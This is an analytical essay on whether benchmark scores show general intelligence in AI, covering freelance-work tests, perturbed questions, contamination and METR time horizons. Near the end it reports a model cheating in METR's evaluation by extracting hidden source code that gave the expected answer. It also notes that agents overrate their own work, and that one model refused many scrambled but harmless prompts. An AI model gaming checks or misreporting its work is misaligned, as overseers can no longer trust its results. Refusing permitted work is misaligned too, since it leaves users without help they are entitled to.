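OpenAI runs GDPval, and its GPT-5.2 Pro, which is no longer a leading model, scored the 74%. Judges preferred the model's work to the expert's in 60% of comparisons, called 14% ties, and preferred the expert's in 26%. On the Levels of AGI scale, this suggests the model was at least Competent at these tasks. But GDPval tasks are self-contained, so the worker doesn't have to find out what the client wants or which files matter.

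The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.

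Some of this improvement came from changes to the test setup rather than from better models. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. Now they have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises their work.

The failures are often visible only to someone who inspects the files. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different stone, plus realistic pictures of it. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a client who looked only at that might have accepted the work without noticing that the accompanying 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

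Research has a similar gap between doing the work and producing something acceptable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. These are only two cases, and researchers may be unusually hard to please about questions they have worked on themselves.

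### Why hard problems can be easier than jobs

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as a project takes a person longer, so the greater length of jobs compared with exam questions doesn't seem to explain why models struggle with them. Time horizons, which rate systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, therefore fit this work poorly. Models still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish some programming jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

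A better explanation is that whoever writes an exam question has already decided what the problem is, removed irrelevant information and made sure that there is a right answer. An employee often has to do these things herself. The APEX-Agents results are consistent with this, since its folders contain documents about unrelated clients and its best score is well below GDPval's, even though its tasks take people less time. However, its developers deliberately made the tasks hard for models, which may also explain the lower score.

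Finished work is also much harder to check than a mathematical answer, which makes it harder to train for. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each project's files in real applications, and calibrated it on results from earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. It was bad at operating professional software, which is also one of the main weaknesses of the models being tested. A developer who rewarded a model for satisfying this judge would partly be training it to produce work that only looks finished. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested automatic judges on 1,373 computer tasks and describes the same difficulty. A long series of actions can appear complete but break one of the instructions, and the judges differed drastically in how reliably they accepted good work and rejected failures.

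Agents also tend to overrate their own work, which supports Marcus's complaint about resourcefulness. But the results improve when a second agent inspects each product as a demanding client would. If the second agent counts as part of the system, then the system has some ability to check itself, which Marcus says language models lack.

Part of the shortfall comes from a lack of breadth rather than depth. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of visual and audio work, which models are generally worse at than text. GPT-5, for example, earned only 4 of the 10 points for vision under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. If a model draws a poor floor plan because it misreads the client's photographs, it has a gap in breadth, and a definition that covers enough domains would already count that against it.

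The objection is out of date if "shallow" means being unable to solve hard problems. If it means not grasping concepts, scores like these can't settle it, because they depend only on the final answer and not on how the model reached it. The objection still holds if it means that models can't yet complete most professional work to the standard a client would accept, though the share they can complete is growing quickly.

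Even this version depends on which people the model has to match. The projects in the Remote Labor Index came from 358 freelancers, none of whom could do them all. An architect probably can't animate an advertisement or arrange a song, so she might complete fewer of the projects than Fable 5. But she could complete nearly all of those in her own field, while Fable 5 falls short on most of the full set. Marcus's phrase "comparable to human intelligence" doesn't specify whether an AGI has to match one versatile person or each professional at her own job. The Levels of AGI scale is closer to the second standard, since it compares a system on each task with people who have the relevant skill.

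### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus has also proposed a test that relies much less on exam-style answers. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and say that four require an ordinary adult's abilities, two an expert's, and four those of the most proficient people. In the order of their list, these are:

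- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies without making anything up; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
- The most proficient people: write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; translate mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

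Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to charity. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000. Developers may adapt a system to each task using up to roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. A panel of judges decides who wins.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks require superintelligence. The consultancy is right that these tasks go well beyond Marcus's own definition, since hardly any human could win even one of the three prizes. The eight-task rule helps only a little, because a system that did everything except the three prizeworthy tasks would have seven and still need at least one of them. Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which seems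 right. But failing the test is weak evidence against AGI if the system fails only the three prizeworthy tasks.

Forrester's own standard has the opposite problem, because it requires very little generality. Forrester counts Astra as "competent AGI" partly because that stage requires a system only to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system may be impressive, but Morris and colleagues use "Competent AGI" for one that equals the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

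The four ordinary tasks are the fairest test of Marcus's definition, and they should be much easier to pass. Yet when Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums. He also complained that sceptics hadn't had early access, so he was describing the published evidence before he could test the model properly.

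Existing results don't match the tasks exactly either. Astra helped to formalise the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but the suggested test for mathematics requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas. In January 2025, before most of the progress in mathematics and paid work, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

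### A job interview that lasts several days

Any published list, including the ten tasks, gives developers something to aim for. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposes the Turing-AGI Test, whose content stays secret until it begins. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional. Each candidate has a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The candidate might, for example, train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

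This would test completeness directly, along with the ability to learn a job from instruction, which no exam on a fixed syllabus measures. It would also avoid the dispute about whether a system may keep notes, because a remote worker can take them. Current systems might struggle with the learning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, but lists continual learning, memory and consistency among the problems researchers still have to solve. The closest existing benchmark may be the one in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which gives agents a series of connected professional assignments where experience from one can help with later ones.

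Passing a test on one job isn't enough to establish generality, however. A system that could do 60% of all computer-based jobs would have a 60% chance of passing if the judge picked one at random. If it had to pass five independently chosen jobs, its chance would fall to about 8%, while a system that could do 95% of jobs would still have a 77% chance. Testing a system on five jobs of several days each, with skilled people doing the same work for comparison, would cost far more than running a benchmark, but much less than sending a robot to university for a degree, as Goertzel proposed.

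## Whether an exam score means the same for a machine as for a student

Employers and universities seldom put candidates through several days of trial work, because an exam is far cheaper and usually good enough. When a student earns a high chemistry mark by answering perhaps fifty questions, her teachers conclude that she could answer thousands of others, follow a laboratory procedure and cope with next year's course. The same mark supports these conclusions about a machine only if the abilities that accompany exam success in students also accompany it in machines.

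### From a chemistry mark to the rest of chemistry

Suppose an exam asks how much water forms when 4 grams of hydrogen burn completely. The answer is 36 grams. A student who gets it right has almost certainly balanced the equation and converted grams into numbers of molecules, so she could probably do the same for methane. She would also suspect a mistake if her calculation gave 3 grams of water, which is less than the hydrogen weighs. The question tests neither further ability, but students who can answer it usually have both, because they have few other ways to arrive at 36.

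The construct validity of the exam depends on facts like these. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that a high benchmark score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the benchmark's construct validity is low. The inference from exam to ability has four premises:

1. The candidate answered most of the questions correctly.
2. A candidate who answers them correctly has worked the answers out and not just remembered them.
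3. A candidate who can work them out understands the concepts and can use them in questions that look different.
4. A candidate who understands the concepts also has the abilities that usually come with them, such as noticing an absurd result or learning the next topic.

Examiners conclude from a good mark on a chemistry exam that the candidate is competent at chemistry in general. The mark shows only that the answers were correct, and examiners rely on long experience with students to infer the rest.

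Experience with students' exam scores may not apply to machines. A model may have seen the questions in training. It may define a concept perfectly and then misapply it, or solve a familiar problem and fail when one condition changes. It may also lack something every chemistry student has. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for science with no lasting memory, which hardly any student could do.

Human test scores also have a long record of predicting outcomes beyond the test. Krakauer notes that the general factor *g* predicts people's job performance, education and health. Models' exam scores have been less predictive so far, since models that score near the maximum on MMLU still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Krakauer adds that developers improve their models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human testing lacks. Students do practise on past papers,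 but developers can change the model itself until its score rises.

### GPT-4's IQ score

In 2023, GPT-4 scored above 100, the human average, on an IQ test. People with average IQs can hold a job, learn to drive and remember what happened last week. Anyone who infers that a machine has the abilities of a person with the same test score must therefore either call GPT-4 an AGI or explain why an IQ test is a bad guide to a machine's abilities when other human tests are good ones.

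This objection applies to any definition built from human tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. The best reply is that they test each of the ten abilities separately instead of inferring them all from one score, so they don't have to assume that whoever reasons well also remembers well. GPT-4, for example, got no points for memory storage or on-the-spot reasoning.

The reply shows that their definition wouldn't have counted GPT-4 as an AGI, but the definition still infers a broad ability from each test. It treats Raven's matrices, for example, as a measure of the ability to spot patterns of every kind. GPT-4's results are a reason to doubt this inference. IQ tests are largely supposed to measure reasoning, yet GPT-4 scored above the human average on one and earned no points for reasoning under the definition. The tests and pass marks differ, so this isn't a strict contradiction,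 but psychologists would be surprised to see it in a person.

### Defining a concept and then misusing it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

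They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of all interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

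Suppose people understand "haiku" in only three ways: correctly, as a 5-8-5 poem, or as any poem of three lines. An examiner shows them a 5-8-5 poem and asks whether it is a haiku. Only people with the correct interpretation will say no, so this one question, called a keystone, is enough to test whether a person understands the concept. But a model might say no for a reason no person would have, such as the poem containing a word that is rare in collections of haiku. The model would pass the test and then misjudge many other poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

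Keystones are a valid test of models, they conclude, if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. To find out, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
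|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 55% | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 40% | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or doesn't fit | 40% | 40% |

In one case GPT-4o explained correctly what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, wrote words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

The two columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate on the yes-or-no task, so that random guessing, which is wrong half the time, counts as 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret. There is a case for doubling, since a model that answered 45% of the questions reliably and guessed the other 55% would also be wrong about 28% of the time. But a reader could easily mistake the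 55% for the share of wrong answers. The post halves the other two rates as well, although the description of the scaling mentions only the task of judging examples.

The post's more serious objection is that students memorise definitions too, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test a human comparison group on the tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't show how often people who can define a slant rhyme fail to write one. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

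Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. In a further analysis, they required models to judge several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and the models' later performance improved only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. This standard is severe, because a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right in only about 35% of cases.

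They also checked whether models contradict themselves. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. This suggests that some of the contradictions came from too little reasoning before answering.

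A second check used MMLU questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade its answers. Claude, for instance, correctly concluded that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. Models disagreed with themselves in about 31% of cases, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this check. This may be because the models also had to write slightly wrong answers and later spot the errors, and a better model may write subtler errors. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published results for newer ones.

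### Three ways to alter a question

Another way to find out whether a model has understood a question is to change it and ask again. An invented example shows the main kinds of change:

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have? | 21 |
| New names and numbers | Omar buys 7 boxes of 5 eggs and breaks 4 eggs. How many whole eggs does he have? | 31 |
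| Irrelevant detail | Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs, 5 of them brown, and breaks 3 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have? | 21 |
| Changed condition | Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and drops 3 boxes, breaking every egg in them. How many whole eggs does she have? | 6 |

A robust system should get all four right. The names, numbers and brown shells don't affect the method, which is to multiply and then subtract. The last version requires subtracting first, so the same method gives the wrong answer.

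Researchers can also vary the size of a change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes families of alterations that increase in severity, such as adding more and more on-topic but unnecessary material. Each altered question must pass checks that its meaning is unchanged before it enters the test. One family instead changes whether the question has an answer.

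A model that recognises the original of an altered exam question can still answer from memory if the right answer stays the same, but its memorised answer will be wrong if the right answer changes. Changing a condition may also make the question harder, in which case a lower score doesn't show that the model was reciting.

### Crossing the river with a bigger boat

In a classic puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them. The wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage, if he leaves either pair alone. He can get them all across in seven crossings. He takes the goat over and returns alone, takes the wolf over and brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over and returns alone, and finally takes the goat over again.

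*Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) reproduces a model's answer to a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle in which the boat can hold the farmer and two of his items. The question asked how he could cross efficiently. Three crossings are enough, because he can take the wolf and the cabbage over, return alone and fetch the goat. The model noted that he could carry up to two items, but then gave the familiar seven-crossing solution, including the unnecessary return trip with the goat. A marker who checked only that nothing was eaten would have accepted this answer.

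Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, instead make the puzzle harder by adding a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when someone holds it. The weight limits rule out the textbook solution, and the solver has to keep track of five constraints at once.

Researchers can also get such puzzles wrong. In a well-known 2025 study, models failed every version of another river puzzle with more than five pairs of travellers. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that these versions have no solution, because the boat holds only three people.

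### What altered questions did to the scores

Several studies in 2024 found that models did worse when researchers made small changes to mathematics problems. One of the best known is GSM-Symbolic by Mirzadeh and colleagues. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the work that exposed models' weaknesses by adding irrelevant numbers or changing superficial wording. In another study, where the best model was GPT-4, changing the numbers in competition problems cut models' scores by 58% to 80% of their original value.

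Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, separated changes that leave the method alone from changes that make it useless. Twelve PhD students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. They wrote two versions of each, changing as little of the wording as possible. Both versions have a different answer from the original, but only one of them can still be solved in the same way. Some of the results, in per cent correct, were:

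| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The two models that reason at length lost almost nothing when the method stayed the same, but 14 to 16 points when it didn't.

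One problem shows how recitation can cause such a loss. In the original version, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit next to each other is 1/12. In the new version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the solver has to find the probability that the first sits beside the second and the second beside the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 further attempts.

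The new problems are also harder, so not all of the loss comes from recitation. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems whose easier versions it had solved, and attributed about 40% of them to memorised methods. The model made errors of this kind on roughly a fifth of all the problems, so recitation would account for failures on about 8% of the problems, though 20 errors are a small sample.

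Scores fell further on easier questions. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to the conditions of elementary school problems. Worked examples helped the models, but they still scored more than 30% lower than on the originals. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models questions whose premises contradicted known facts, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for one and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the other. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Models solved the originals almost perfectly, but on the variants OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

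Some of those variants are odd enough to confuse people too. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The solver has to decide which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

### Results from 2026

Golikov and colleagues tested eight models on AIME competition problems after scrambling the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, or interleaving it with another problem letter by letter. They always told the model how to decode the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many scrambled prompts, which fails the user but is not a mathematical mistake. The accuracy of some freely downloadable models fell by up to 54% on average.

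This is good evidence that the best models can read badly garbled text. It is weaker evidence that they reason about the problems, because the problems come from public competitions in 2024 and 2025. The scrambling left the answers unchanged, so a model that decoded enough of a problem to recognise it could have remembered the answer.

Altered riddles avoid this weakness. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people from Princeton University's participant pool answered six questions each. The table gives the percentage correct for three of the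 newer models and one predecessor of each from OpenAI and Google:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

More than 90% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

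One could defend the models on the grounds that almost every question of this form in their training data had a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed one. They are right about the question as written, but asking how a cowboy can arrive on Friday and leave on Monday after three days does sound like posing a riddle.

A bigger limitation is that, by their account, none of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Reasoning before answering makes a large difference on problems of this kind. Patel and colleagues wrote 820 problems, many of which require a solver to notice something wrong with the question. On these, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about one unit higher with reasoning than without it, on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans roughly three units.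 The models in the table may therefore score much higher with extended reasoning.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on altered versions of scientific tasks that take several exchanges to complete. When the alteration affected the data or statistics, the models went through the steps almost as usual but got the wrong result more often. Their progress through the task fell by less than 4 points, while their accuracy fell by between 34 and 53 points. Some of the models with the best scores on unaltered tasks lost more than weaker ones.

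Scores clearly drop less than they used to when a problem is changed in a way that leaves the method the same. Models of GPT-4's generation lost more than half their score when the numbers were changed, while o1-mini lost nothing. Progress has been uneven on changes that require a different approach. Google's score on the altered riddles nearly doubled from one model to the next, while OpenAI's fell slightly. There appear to be no published results on GSM-Symbolic, *MATH-Perturb* or the altered riddles for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026, so it is not yet known how much of the weakness remains.

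Better scores on these tests also won't settle whether an exam score means the same for a machine as for a student. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that developers commonly make models more robust by adding altered questions to the training data. A model trained on thousands of riddles without tricks would probably stop answering riddles as if they had tricks. That would be useful, but its score would be as hard to interpret as a high mark after practice on thousands of past papers. Graders would need to alter questions in ways the developers hadn't thought of.

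### How researchers detect contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the exam questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but outsiders rarely have the data.

Outsiders can instead test whether a model has memorized a question. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle, asked it to continue word for word, and scored the continuation by the longest sequence of words it shared with the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which would be very unlikely if the riddles had not been in their training data.

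Remembering a riddle helped models solve the original but hurt them on the altered version. When recall was one standard deviation better, the odds of solving the original were 43% higher and the odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. A model with a 50% chance on each would go to about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

However, failing a completion test doesn't show that the data were clean. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost exactly but closely paraphrased many others. A model could also learn an answer from an online discussion without memorising the wording of the question. Passing the test doesn't show that a model can't reason, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude but still solved 86% of the altered ones.

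Another method is to compare a model's scores on questions it has and hasn't seen. The MATH benchmark has separate problems for training and testing. Among the hardest problems that Huang and colleagues selected, a small model called MetaMath solved 32.3% of those from the training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. When they changed the training problems so that the same solution method still worked, its score on them fell to 7.3%. Almost all of its apparent advantage on the training problems came from having seen them.

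Patel and colleagues published 615 of their benchmark's problems and kept 205 private so that a model's scores on the two sets could be compared. If a future model does much better on the public problems, it has probably trained on them. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult and the private one stays private. New exams, such as the University of Tokyo's 2026 papers, serve the same purpose until they too become training data.

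### Whether people fail altered questions too

People also answer the question they expected instead of the one in front of them, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A single silly mistake therefore doesn't prove that a model understands nothing. For the same reason, a drop in a model's score should be treated with caution when nobody has measured the drop for people. Huang and colleagues, for example, report no human scores, and their new problems are harder than the originals, so a good student would presumably lose marks on them too.

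People also tried the riddles, and their results support the critics only in part. They solved 80.5% of the altered riddles, far more than the models' average of 50.7%, but fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. People tended to take the original riddles too literally, while the models made the opposite mistake of finding tricks in plain questions. Fascendini and colleagues note that children, too, often overuse a strategy they have just learned, and only later work out when it applies.

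The comparison on the original riddles is less fair. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept answers from models that could recite it. Because of this exclusion, the study also can't show whether knowing the original misleads people as it misleads models. To find out, researchers could teach people the 30 riddles, wait a week and then give them the altered versions.

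Until someone does this, a definition of AGI that requires robustness, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, could at least base its pass mark on people's scores on the same altered questions. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass on these riddles and Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, although Claude did slightly better on the original versions.

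## Reliability over repeated and long tasks

A system could solve as many altered riddles as people do and still miss different ones each time it took the test. A student who answers 80% of exam questions correctly may get the top grade, because each mistake only loses her a mark. A payroll clerk with the same error rate would soon lose his job, because he would pay one employee in five the wrong amount.

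Candidates also answer each exam question only once. An exam doesn't show whether they would get the same question right tomorrow, or could do twenty things correctly in a row when each depends on the one before.

### One success or five

Suppose a system has probability $p$ of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its average accuracy is $p$. Over $k$ attempts,

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k.$$

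Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If a system succeeds on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 99.97% and its pass^5 is 33%, so a company could truthfully report 80%, 99.97% or 33% for the same system. Pass@k is relevant when someone can easily recognise a good attempt, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof, while pass^k is relevant when every attempt counts, as in payroll.

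These formulas fail if the attempts aren't independent. The two chemistry candidates from the beginning, one of whom always missed the same questions while the other could miss any of them, would look like this with an average of 80%:

| System | Average accuracy | At least one success in 5 | Success in all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

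Actual models fall between the two. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, it would complete about 34% of all tasks on all six attempts and 66% on at least one. With an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, those figures would be 1.6% and 98.4%. Repeating a task therefore helps less than the formula suggests, but success on every attempt is much more common.

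Developers have begun to publish how often their models succeed on every attempt at the same task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest Astra model correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in a test of spreadsheet and document analysis. Its average accuracy could be between 62.5%, if it always missed the other questions, and 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once.

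### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step has to succeed, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the whole task

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of the time. To complete it 80% of the time, the system needs a success rate per step of

$$0.8^{1/20} \approx 98.9\%.$$

Small improvements in per-step reliability then matter a great deal, even if an examiner would hardly notice the difference between marks of 98.9 and 99.9. At 99.9% per step, the system could complete tasks of 223 steps 80% of the time, about eleven times as many steps as at 98.9%.

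Correlated errors can raise or lower the share of tasks a system completes. If the system misreads the instructions in 5% of runs and then gets every step wrong, but makes no other mistakes, it completes 95% of its tasks. If each run of a 20-step task instead contains exactly one error, on a random step, the accuracy per step is still 95% but the system never completes a task. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor predictor of performance on long tasks unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

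The calculation also assumes that every error is final. If the system notices and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, its effective success rate per step is $p+(1-p)c$. With $p$ still at 95%, a $c$ of 80% raises the effective rate to 99% and the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 82%, although the system is no better at getting a step right the first time.

Greater reliability seems to be a large part of how agents have improved. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes agents' progress mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

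A system can correct an error only if it notices the error while it can still be undone. A programmer can run a faulty program, read the error message and try again, but money sent to the wrong account may be gone. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's tasks on similar grounds, noting METR's own admission that very few of them penalize mistakes.

### METR's time horizons

To measure how AI agents perform on long tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do rather than how long it works, since the agent is usually several times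 faster than the person.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older set of tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer set) | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

For Opus 4.5, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon almost eleven times shorter. If the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon is 27 minutes, which suggests that it fails some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

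The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days. At that rate, with a gap as large as Opus 4.5's, the 80% horizon would take a little over 14 months to reach the current 50% horizon. Metavert also concludes that the ratio between the two isn't shrinking. Mythos Preview's ratio is at least five, but its 50% horizon is only a lower bound, so this doesn't show that the ratio has fallen.

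Many employers would want to know the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report one. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives about seven seconds, which illustrates why. Measuring it properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The published horizons have other problems:

- METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, because too few of its tasks are hard enough. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out.
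- When METR (2026) introduced its newer set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but the figures in the two rows above aren't strictly comparable.
- Human time is an uneven guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
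- Some successes come from cheating. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Fithian's finding makes the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 especially uncertain. That horizon is 27 minutes, in the range where difficulty hardly changes with task length, so a small change in the model's success rate could change the estimate a lot.

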